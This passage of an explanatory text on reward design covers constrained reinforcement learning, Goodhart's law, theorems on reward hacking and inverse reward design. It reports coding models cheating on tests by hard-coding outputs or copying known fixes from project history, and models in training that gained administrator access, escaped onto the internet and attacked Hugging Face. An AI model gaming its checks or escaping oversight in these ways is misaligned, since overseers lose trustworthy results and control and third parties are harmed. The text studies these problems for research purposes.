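- a maximum number of larger totes on the floor, because of the building's layout
- a minimum ratio of source totes to destination totes
- a maximum number of totes queuing at the human stations
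- a maximum number of totes queuing at the robot stations

The ratio is needed because the reward counts only the totes that the stations empty. Suppose a source tote holds 12 items. If they all fit into one other tote, the station handles two totes to empty one. If they must go into small gaps in four other totes, the station handles five totes for the same reward. According to Sengupta and colleagues, limiting the use of destination totes reduces later tote swaps.

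The problem is worse if a destination tote can start out empty, because moving everything from one tote into an empty one counts as emptying a tote but frees no space. Requiring two source totes for every destination tote would prevent this, because emptying two totes could then fill at most one empty tote.

### The learner and the regulator

Sengupta and colleagues handle the limits by letting the weights change during training. Two parts of the program take turns. The *learner* looks for the policy with the highest reward, and the *regulator* sets a price for each limit. The learner's reward is roughly

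totes emptied per hour + price₁ × room under limit 1 + … + price₄ × room under limit 4

where the room is negative if the policy breaks the limit. In each round, the learner trains on this combined reward for 30 runs of ten simulated days. The program then tests the new policy and measures the room under each limit. The regulator raises the price of every broken limit in proportion to the excess, and lowers the price wherever there is room to spare, though never below zero. The learner then trains again with the new prices.

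Mathematicians call such prices *Lagrange multipliers*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one as "a learned price of constraint violation". In game-theoretic terms, the learner tries to maximise the combined reward and the regulator tries to minimise it. If both play well enough over many rounds, their average strategies approach a balance in which neither could gain much by changing. The multipliers for the limits on large totes and robot queues stayed at zero throughout the experiment, because policies largely met those limits anyway. The other two multipliers rose and fell repeatedly.

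Someone still has to choose how far the regulator moves a price in each round, but Ramirez and colleagues found this much easier than choosing a fixed weight. They trained a program to sort examples into two classes and required it to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one of them. They tried 20 fixed weights, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, while the other six raised it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable price, 15 of them reached the target. The program trained with an adjustable price was also more accurate, at 84 per cent compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight.

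In another of their examples, finding a fixed weight took seven training runs, whereas an adjustable weight can reach the target in one. The saving is probably smaller in the warehouse study, because its learner has to train again in every round.

### When errors cancel

The stacking example shows how the two can fail to agree on a policy. With a limit of 60 seconds, the learner maximises

cubic metres stored + price × (60 − seconds)

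Suppose the weight on retrieval time starts at 7, and the regulator raises it by 0.05 for every second over the limit and lowers it by 0.05 for every second under. Deep stacking scores 900 − 140 = 760, shallow stacking scores 740 and medium stacking 700, so the learner picks deep stacking. Retrieval takes 80 seconds, 20 over the limit, so the weight rises to 8. Shallow stacking now scores 760 and deep stacking 740, so the learner switches to shallow stacking. Retrieval falls to 40 seconds, the weight drops back to 7, and the cycle starts again.

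Over many rounds, retrieval takes 60 seconds and the warehouse stores 750 cubic metres on average. These averages meet the limit and beat the 700 cubic metres of medium stacking. But half the policies break the limit, and the learner never picks medium stacking. Sengupta and colleagues call this *error cancellation*. They give the example of a safe path with danger on both sides, where a policy that always strays left and one that always strays right can look safe when averaged.

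Whether fast days can offset slow ones depends on what the limit is for. A mixture may be acceptable if a contract sets an average retrieval time over the year, but not if the limit protects workers from overload, because a quiet Monday doesn't reduce an excessive workload on Tuesday.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where alternating is acceptable. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and otherwise as much time as possible in the corridor between them. From the corridor it must enter a room, and from a room it can stay or return to the corridor. Tossing a coin at every step meets the requirement exactly, but no fixed weights make that the only best policy. Suppose each step in the corridor earns 1 point. If both rooms earn less than 1 point, the best policy returns to the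 corridor as often as it can, which leaves too little time for the two rooms. If one room earns more than 1 point and more than the other room, the best policy is to stay there for ever. If all three earn 1 point, every policy scores the same.

They solve this by continuing to adjust the prices after training has ended. The robot has learned what to do at every combination of prices, and a room's price rises while the robot spends too little time there. The price therefore records how much more time the robot needs to spend in that room, much like the running totals that a designer can add to the state. They proved that the robot's long-run averages meet all the requirements, although it may be breaking one at any given moment.

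When a single policy has to respect the limit, the designer can stop giving credit for unused room. Sengupta and colleagues propose counting any policy within a limit as having an excess of zero, so that its unused room can't offset another policy's breach. In the stacking example the score becomes

cubic metres stored − price × (seconds above 60)

Shallow stacking now scores 600 and medium stacking 700, whatever the penalty weight. Deep stacking scores 900 minus 20 times the weight, so medium stacking scores highest at any weight above 10. A loophole remains because a policy could choose between deep and shallow stacking by coin toss each morning and still average 60 seconds. Measuring the excess separately for each day would close it.

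The researchers also proved that, under this change, testing each round's policy in simulation and picking the best one is likely to give a score close to the game's balance point. The closeness depends partly on how far the mixture's score exceeds the average score of its members. That difference is largest when errors cancel a lot, so the guarantee is weakest when the problem is most serious. Their experiments used the original method and still regularly produced policies that met all four limits at once across 20 repetitions.

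Another approach is to damp the swings in the penalty weight. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the usual method adjusts the weight using only the accumulated excess, so it tends to react late and overshoot. They also use the current excess and its trend. Damping alone wouldn't help a learner that jumps straight to the best of the three stacking plans, since medium stacking isn't the best at any weight. It can help when the learner changes gradually. Ramirez and colleagues used a damped weight on a small mathematical problem that no fixed weight can solve, and the method settled on the right answer at every limit they tried. Researchers are still working on better ways to adjust the weight, such as the smoother rule in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

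### What the limits cost

Sengupta and colleagues compared one of the policies that met every limit with random actions and with a policy trained only to empty totes:

| | Meets every limit | Random actions | Trained only to empty totes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.52 | 9.19 | 61.81 |
| Room: larger totes | 362.62 | 359.15 | 370.62 |
| Room: source-to-destination ratio | 10.81 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
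| Room: human stations | 83.21 | −32.99 | −563.23 |
| Room: robot stations | 258.23 | 571.01 | 743.68 |

The policy trained only to empty totes exceeded the capacity of the human stations by 563 and narrowly missed the required ratio. It also left more robot capacity unused than random actions did. People are the safer choice in the simulation because they can handle any item. The simulation estimates a robot's chance of emptying a tote as one divided by the number of items in it, which is only 10 per cent for a ten-item tote. People at these stations are also needed for other work, but the reward for emptied totes doesn't account for this.

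The policy that met every limit gave more of the work to robots. It emptied more than twice as many totes as random actions, but only a third as many as the policy without limits. Some of that loss may be avoidable, because the researchers present this policy as representative and don't show that it is the best within the limits. It left 83 units of human capacity unused, which a better policy might have used to empty more totes.

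The study doesn't give the values of the limits, so it is hard to tell how large an excess of 563 is relative to them. It also doesn't compare the method with a carefully tuned weighted sum or with the rules a real warehouse uses. The results show that the method can find workable policies in a simulation with several competing demands, but not how much it would improve on current practice.

### What the designer still has to decide

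A limit, like a reward for reaching a threshold, gives the system no reason to do better than the limit requires. If the manager would give up some storage for shorter queues at the human stations, queue length should be in the reward too. Limits also don't control effects that nobody thought to limit.

The wording of a limit can be as ambiguous as the original goal. The sprinkler rule requires 18 inches between sprinklers and the "material below". A hospital laboratory worker asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, whether this covered only items directly under a sprinkler. OSHA (2008) replied that the limit is a horizontal plane across the whole storage area, because the sprays from neighbouring sprinklers must overlap. Shelves against a wall are exempt, while tyres and high racks can require more than 18 inches. A designer who ruled out only the placements directly beneath sprinklers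 would have followed a natural reading of the rule but left the fire protection inadequate.

Choosing the number can be difficult too. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers first had to train a system without limits to find out what values were realistic. They prefer limits on how often something happens, such as "on lava at most 1 per cent of the time", because people can understand these without running an experiment. A warehouse could similarly allow 1 per cent of orders to be late. But this limit treats an order that is an hour late the same as one that is a month late, so the manager may want a second limit for long delays.

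Prices can help with these decisions. In the stacking example the price averages 7.5, which means that relaxing the limit from 60 to 61 seconds would let the mixture use deep stacking slightly more often and store 7.5 more cubic metres on average. So a limit implies an exchange rate, which the manager can see and reject. A price of zero means that relaxing the limit slightly would gain nothing. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a price that keeps rising is often a sign that the system can't meet the limit at all. They also caution that a system may meet a limit in training and break it on new data. Sengupta and colleagues suggest setting limits slightly tighter than necessary, which leaves a margin for error but gives up some output.

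## Why a nearly right reward can produce bad behaviour

Even with careful weights and limits, most reward functions are only nearly right, because measurements contain errors and no list of aims is complete. Training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the system can learn to exploit a rare or slight error routinely, even if an error that small would often be harmless in everyday life.

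### Goodhart's law

Suppose a sensor estimates how full a bin is. The reading is exactly right for 999 out of every 1,000 arrangements of boxes, and none of those arrangements fills more than 90 per cent of the bin. In the remaining arrangement, a tall box blocks the sensor, which reads 100 per cent although the bin is 40 per cent full. The sensor's average error across all arrangements is just 0.06 percentage points.

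If a sensor wrongly gives its highest reading to one in every 1,000 arrangements, a robot that tries ten at random and keeps the one with the highest reading has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing a misread arrangement. The chance rises to 63 per cent if the robot tries 1,000 arrangements, and to over 99.99 per cent if it tries 10,000. The sensor is equally accurate in all three cases, but a more thorough search is more likely to reach the arrangements it misreads.

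A measure can also fail without sensor error if the search goes beyond the range in which people have used it. Suppose a company has always packed between 50 and 80 litres into its 100-litre bins, and about one litre in 50 arrives broken. Within that range, the volume packed closely predicts the volume that arrives intact. Then a robot learns to pack 95 litres by pressing the boxes together, and a third of the goods break. The customer receives about 63 intact litres, roughly the same as from a bin packed to 65 litres before the change.

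This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Dharna and colleagues quote its usual summary, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and illustrate it with the dungeon game NetHack. Agents win NetHack so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers often use the game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

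Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify which measures will fail or how badly. Theorists have tried to make it more precise, partly by asking whether any useful proxy is completely safe.

### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two reward functions, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which

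J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

One standard for a proxy reward is that switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. A proxy that gives every policy the same score meets this standard, but a robot can't learn anything from it.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because whenever one choice of rooms earns more points than another, the owner likes it at least as much. A reward for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, the things a proxy reward leaves out must not matter more in total than any single thing it includes.

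Even the safe reward becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time. Policy A earns more points on average (0.5 against 0.4) but gives the owner fewer clean rooms (an average of 0.5 against 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When the learner can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is safe only if it ranks them in exactly the same order as the true reward. (The exception is a true reward that is indifferent between all policies.)

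The main step is easiest to follow for a robot that can choose its policy by drawing lots at the start of a run. If the proxy is safe, some policy is the best under both rewards and another is the worst under both. Under each reward, every other policy is exactly as good as some mixture of these two. Suppose a way of packing is as good as a mixture with a 60 per cent chance of the best policy under the proxy, but only a 40 per cent chance under the true reward. The proxy then ranks the packing above a mixture with a 50 per cent chance of the best policy, while the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy isn't safe. To avoid every such reversal, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

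The proof for robots that respond only to the current state is more geometrical. It uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state.

The problem remains if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies with very little randomness. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those that take one fixed action in each state, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. That proxy may be no easier to measure than the true reward, though.

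This standard is very strict because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the robot is to learn either policy. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They caution that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out complete safety for almost any simplified reward, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect.

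### What happens to the aims left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied how much damage can result when a reward covers only some of a person's aims. In their model, the person wants more of several things that all draw on a shared resource. The robot's reward depends on only some of those things, and the robot increases that reward as far as it can.

The original example is a website that recommends content, but the same numbers can describe a warehouse. Suppose the manager cares equally about storage, speed, careful handling and clear aisles, and wants the highest total score. Space and working time are limited, which we represent by capping the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100. The warehouse starts out careful and uncluttered, and the robot earns reward only for storage and speed.

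| Stage | Storage and speed (each) | Care and clear aisles (each) | Robot's reward | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises at every stage. The manager's total also rises at first, because the warehouse had been neglecting storage and speed, but it ends lower than it began. In the final stage, which is especially wasteful, the robot gains about 0.1 points of reward while the manager loses 2 points of care and clear aisles.

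Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot in their model settles into a final state, everything left out of the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If the aisles were any clearer than that, the robot could still raise its score by putting goods in them, so it wouldn't have settled.

The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted aims can fall. Clear aisles can't fall below zero in the table, but a warehouse that nobody can escape in a fire may be far worse than an untidy one. A second theorem gives conditions under which the manager's total will eventually fall below any given level. At least one omitted aim must be able to fall far enough, and the trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, in the sense that for any given level of the total, the possible states above it form a bounded set. This second condition fails if each unit of storage always takes up one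 unit of clear aisle and the manager values the two equally, because the robot could then keep trading one for the other without harm. It typically holds when each further unit of storage is worth less to the manager or requires giving up more clear aisle.

The assumption of a shared resource does not always hold. It fits Amazon's policy trained only to empty totes, because that policy overloaded human workers whose time was not part of the reward. But turning labels outwards takes up no space, so a reward for storage gives a robot no reason to turn them inwards. The model also assumes that the robot reaches the highest possible score or gets arbitrarily close to it, whereas real training often stops well short.

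### Rewarding free space for its own sake

A reward can also go wrong by including something that the manager wants only as a means to something else. Free space, such as an empty loading bay, is worth having only if someone eventually uses it to fill an order. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small example to show that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible result.

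The example has three states, which can stand for three kinds of day in a warehouse. An ordinary day earns nothing. A day with the loading bay empty loses 1 point in rent, but lets the robot fill a large order the next day, which earns 20 points. Other goods then take over the bay, and the robot can't empty it again for 20 days on average. Another large order is always waiting.

If a robot fills every order it can, each cycle lasts about 22 days, with 20 ordinary days, one day with the bay empty and one day for the order. The robot earns 20 − 1 = 19 points per cycle, or 0.86 points a day.

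Now suppose the designer wants to encourage free space and scores a day with the bay empty at +1 instead of −1, a small change next to the 20 points for an order. The cycle now earns 21 points, or 0.95 a day, but a robot that empties the bay once and keeps it empty earns 1 point every day from then on. This is now the highest-scoring policy, although it actually loses the company 1 point a day and never fills an order.

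The designer's mistake is an easy one to make, because an empty bay really is valuable. Counting the rewards likely to follow, it puts the warehouse about 17 points ahead of an ordinary day. Marklund and colleagues use the term *conflation* for mixing this forward-looking value into the reward:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is between 0 and 1. In the warehouse example, the robot does best by keeping the bay empty once β exceeds about 0.11. If an order were worth 200 points and emptying the bay took 200 days, β would only have to exceed about 0.01. They proved that any fixed amount of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

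Potential-based shaping would avoid this, because keeping the bay empty would earn no further bonus after the first day.

The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other settings when the most rewarding states are hard to return to and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Both conditions matter. For example, if emptying the bay took one day, the cycle would last three days and earn 7 points a day under the flawed reward, so the robot would keep filling orders. They also cite an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

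### What happened as agents became more capable

None of these theorems shows that a trained system will find the flaw in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in what Skalse and colleagues describe as the first peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies by hand for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. Training led to reward hacking with five of the nine.

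They also varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but kept the stopped car from finishing its journey.

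In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind once its capability passed a certain point, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called this a *phase transition*. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

The researchers chose these proxies because they were flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

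### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, divide reward hacking into two overlapping types. In the first, the reward counts the wrong thing, and in the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent earn it without doing the task. A designer would usually fix the reward in the first case and the environment in the second.

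Both problems came up when researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back on some units. Suppose such a unit has 100 points of health and 50 points of shields. Destroying it straight away earns 150. Removing its shields four times, letting them grow back in between, earns 200, and the unit is still there to attack. The agents learned to do much the same instead of destroying the enemy.

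Jakob Foerster described experiments without these extra rewards for damage. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win battles. They then found that the agents were running out of the area that the training software controlled. This handed the units over to the game's own computer player, which played well enough to raise the reward. Winning was the right thing to reward, so the researchers changed the boundary to keep the computer player out. They could also have penalised the agents for leaving the area, which is why Dharna and colleagues consider the line between the two types fuzzy.

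A packing robot could similarly leave boxes for a helpful worker to pack. The bins would be properly full, so this would count as a success under a reward for full bins.

### Language models that pass the tests

Both types also occur when developers train language models to write software. The model usually gets a programming task, and automatic tests determine its reward. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing a program that works.

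A model can pass tests without solving the task by *hard-coding* the expected outputs. If a test checks that a program sorts 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, the model can write a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for that input and does nothing useful with any other. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding agents in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each cheated explicitly in some runs.

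*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes another shortcut. Many training tasks for coding models come from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a project as it was before someone fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. But some copies of the projects still contained the history of later changes, including the correct fix. A model could list the whole history with one command and copy the answer.

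The Qwen team built a blocker to prevent this, but the model found many new ways to cheat later in training. After improving the blocker, the team inspected the model's runs by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) traces the same problem to a fault in a widely used set of coding tasks. The MiMo team looked for signs of the shortcut by counting commands that search a project's history, then applied the official fix to its own training tasks.

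A model that hard-codes the expected outputs exploits a flaw in the reward, because the tests check too few inputs. If the model copies an existing fix, the flaw is in the environment, which gave it access to that fix. The copied code may be excellent and should pass the tests, but the developers wanted the model to learn how to repair bugs, and copying won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

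A tendency to cheat can carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models in an environment that allowed cheating, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on a separate collection of programming problems. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 3 per cent of the new problems before training and 38 per cent after both stages. Another, Qwen3-8B, cheated on 3 per cent after the worked examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so most of its cheating appeared in the second stage. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited flawed specifications. All the leading models it tested did so to some extent, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least.

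Cheating also makes models look better at programming than they are. When Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, retested models in 2026 under stricter conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 91 to 82 per cent. On a different benchmark, Cursor's own model had the largest drop. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor also had an AI model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on that second benchmark, and it judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Opus 4.8 might have solved some of these problems without looking up the answer.

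The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero's overview is for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, but it includes results on both sides. Cursor found that newer models cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, whereas more capable models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Although 37.5 per cent is still a lot, the pattern that Pan and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable, and developers can make a model both more capable and less inclined to cheat.

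### When nearly right is good enough

Many imperfect rewards work well. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did not lead to reward hacking, and robots rewarded by volume do learn to pack bins. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice if they took some care. Avoiding it is easiest when a system has few actions available, like the program that only chose a zone for each returning shelf.

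But a reward function's success with one agent is weak evidence that it will work with a stronger one. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which agents had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new agent, better at exploring, succeeded 40 per cent of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters keep changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Earlier methods, which often failed at the task, had never found this flaw.

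It is also fair to object that the theorems cover policies no robot would ever learn. A proxy can be safe enough if its error is small for every policy that the robot might actually reach. Suppose the proxy return is always within 2 points of the true return. Let P be the policy with the highest proxy return and T the policy that is really best. Then

true return of P ≥ proxy return of P − 2 ≥ proxy return of T − 2 ≥ true return of T − 4

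So the robot loses at most 4 points, however thoroughly it searches.

Whether a nearly right reward produces bad behaviour depends on its largest error rather than its average error. The bin sensor was off by only 0.06 percentage points on average, but by 60 for the arrangement the robot chose. The reward for free space was wrong by 2 points on days when the bay was empty, which matters little if the bay is empty one day in 22, but a lot if it is empty every day. A designer who checks a reward only on ordinary behaviour will therefore miss the errors that matter most. Restricting what the robot can do helps because it removes policies for which the error might be large.

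Another option is to stop training before further gains in the proxy start to harm the real goal. In the warehouse with four aims, the best time to stop is when the reward reaches 10, but the reward keeps rising after that, so the designer can't tell when to stop from the reward alone. Someone has to measure care and clear aisles separately. Even a measure too slow or expensive for training, such as a monthly inspection for damaged goods, can help. Early stopping works best when performance declines gradually. After a sudden drop, like those in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the next inspection may come too late.

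Designers can also correct the reward as they go. At the start of the warehouse example, raising storage from 1 to 2 uses only 3 of the 100 available units (4 − 1), while raising care from 7 to 8 would use 15 (64 − 49), so the manager is right to reward storage and speed at first. If the robot goes past the point where all four scores are 5, the manager should start rewarding care and clear aisles instead.

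Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updates like these produce steady improvement under certain conditions. The person must know which aims matter most at each moment, the robot must not change too much between updates, and anything it takes from the omitted aims must go towards the rewarded ones. Without that last condition, the robot might wreck something important for a tiny gain before the next update, and the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. They also showed that a higher score is always a real improvement if the robot leaves everything outside its reward exactly as it was. But it is hard to make a robot protect many things that nobody has written down.

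Corrections worked for the StarCraft agents and Qwen's coding model because the researchers looked at the systems' behaviour and could change the set-up before the exploits did lasting harm. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), also from the Qwen team, reports that well-targeted checks can suppress reward hacking. But it concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, so the checks have to improve too.

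OpenAI had less success with corrections in 2026, according to Rogero. For more than two months, models in training had exploited an internal software system to pass messages, and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

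## Getting the reward from people or from language models

Designers who correct a reward after each exploit still have to write the final formula themselves, but they can hand over some of that work. A robot can treat the written formula as a clue to what the designer meant, a program can fit a formula to people's choices between outcomes, or a language model can write the formula as code and revise it after each training run. All three methods depend on information from people, so a mistake that would have been in the formula can be in that information instead.

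### A written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer tests a packing robot on tins and cardboard boxes and adjusts the reward formula until the robot packs them well. The designer never thought about glass, so the formula has no term for it, and a robot that follows the formula literally will crush a box of wine glasses to gain a litre of space. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a formula is evidence only of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

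Their method starts with a list of candidate goals. For each one, it calculates how likely the designer would have been to write this formula if that were the real goal. It assumes that designers make mistakes but tend to choose formulas that work well in the test situations. If V(f, g) is how good the behaviour produced by formula f is in those situations, judged by goal g, then

chance of writing f = exp(β × V(f, g)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × V(f′, g)) over every formula f′ the designer could have written

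The constant β (beta) represents the designer's skill. When β is zero, the designer picks formulas at random, and a larger β makes good choices more likely.

For example, suppose the designer could have written either of two formulas. With a penalty for blocking the walkway, the robot packs 80 litres and keeps the walkway clear. Without the penalty, it packs 90 litres and blocks the walkway. Under one candidate goal, a blocked walkway counts as a loss of 30 litres, so the two results are worth 80 and 60. Under the other, only litres count, so the results are worth 80 and 90. With β = 0.1, a designer with the first goal would include the penalty 88 per cent of the time, and a designer with the second goal 27 per cent of the time. The designer did include it. If the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or 77 per cent.

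We can split each candidate goal into two versions, one with no penalty for crushing the glasses and one with a penalty of 100 litres. The tests included no glass, so the robot would have behaved identically and scored the same under both versions. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer either. A literal reading sets the penalty for broken glass to zero, while inverse reward design treats it as uncertain.

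The sum in the formula is hard to calculate because the designer could have written any of a vast number of reward formulas, and each requires working out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of reward formulas. The other works out how the robot would behave in the tests under the reward formula the designer wrote, then treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations by the designer.

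### Caution in unfamiliar situations

When the robot has several candidate goals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them. Averaging the candidates would waste the information about uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with a single average reward. Suppose one plan packs 90 litres by putting a heavy box on the glasses, and another packs 80 litres with the glasses on top. If the penalty for broken glass could be either 0 or 100, the first plan scores either 90 or −10. The second scores 80 either way, so the robot chooses it.

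Worst-case planning requires all the candidate reward functions to share a zero point. Adding 1,000 to every plan's score under one candidate wouldn't change which plan scores highest under it, but that candidate would never be the worst case. The researchers got the best results by setting the value of the behaviour seen in testing to zero under every candidate.

They tested the method in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target and stay off the grass. The maps used to design the reward contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 per cent of the squares in the new maps were lava. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove through the lava, and the cautious robot did so much less often. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt,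 grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

In another version, two sensors had always agreed during design but disagreed about some of the new squares. The literal robot went to squares that registered as the target on only one sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both. If a packing robot's height sensor and camera had agreed on every bin in testing, the robot could similarly avoid building the tower of boxes under the height sensor.

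The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a new type of crate that is stronger than the old ones. If enough of the stock is unfamiliar, the robot may leave much of the bin empty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such a robot will need to ask the designer questions.

With this method, the designer doesn't have to foresee every hazard, but someone has to record the test situations and choose the candidate goals. If no candidate goal penalises anything connected with broken glass, the robot has no reason to be careful with glass. The method also assumes that the robot's behaviour in testing was roughly what the designer wanted. If the robot built towers in the tests and nobody noticed, that would count as evidence that the designer wanted towers. Staff can easily see when a robot is too cautious, because it leaves space unused, but they may not discover that a candidate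 goal is missing until something breaks.

### When the designer is wrong about the robot

A designer can also misunderstand how the robot or its surroundings work. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The robot's supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward the supervisor considers correct will favour the switch they believe is safe, so the robot will press the unsafe one. A reward that led the robot to the safe state would look like a mistake to the supervisor. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward for a method such as inverse reward design to find.

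Their example depends on the supervisor being able to reward only the pressing of a switch, because rewards are attached to actions and the robot can't act after reaching either state. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there. Designers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding results, but they may still leave out a penalty for something they wrongly think the robot can't do.

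The proposed method tries to recover the expectations behind a reward, meaning the states the person wants the robot to reach or avoid. It uses two models of the task, one as the person imagines it and one as it really is. The method first finds the best policies for the written reward in the imagined version. A state that none of these policies visits might be forbidden, and a state that all of them visit might be a goal. The method then looks for a policy in the real version that avoids every state that might be forbidden and reaches every possible goal. If there isn't one, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

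Suppose a manager rewards a robot for taking crates to the loading bay and believes that the main aisle is the only quick route. The best routes the manager imagines all use the aisle and avoid the staff corridor, so the aisle might be a goal too, and the corridor might be forbidden. If shelving now blocks the aisle, no real route meets all these conditions, so the program would ask whether the robot has to visit the aisle and whether it has to avoid the corridor.

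Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid, the largest 12 squares by 12. The program needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the grid, and averaged less than four minutes on every grid. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations. But that version skipped the inference about candidate goals and couldn't ask questions, so we can't conclude much about the original method from the comparison. The answers to the program's questions were simulated and always correct.

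The designer does not have to understand the robot perfectly, but the method needs an accurate model of what the designer believes, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume is available. In a real warehouse, telling the manager about the blocked aisle may be easier than modelling the manager's ignorance of it. An error in the model could also go unnoticed, because the program queries the designer only when it finds a conflict.

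### Choosing between imagined outcomes

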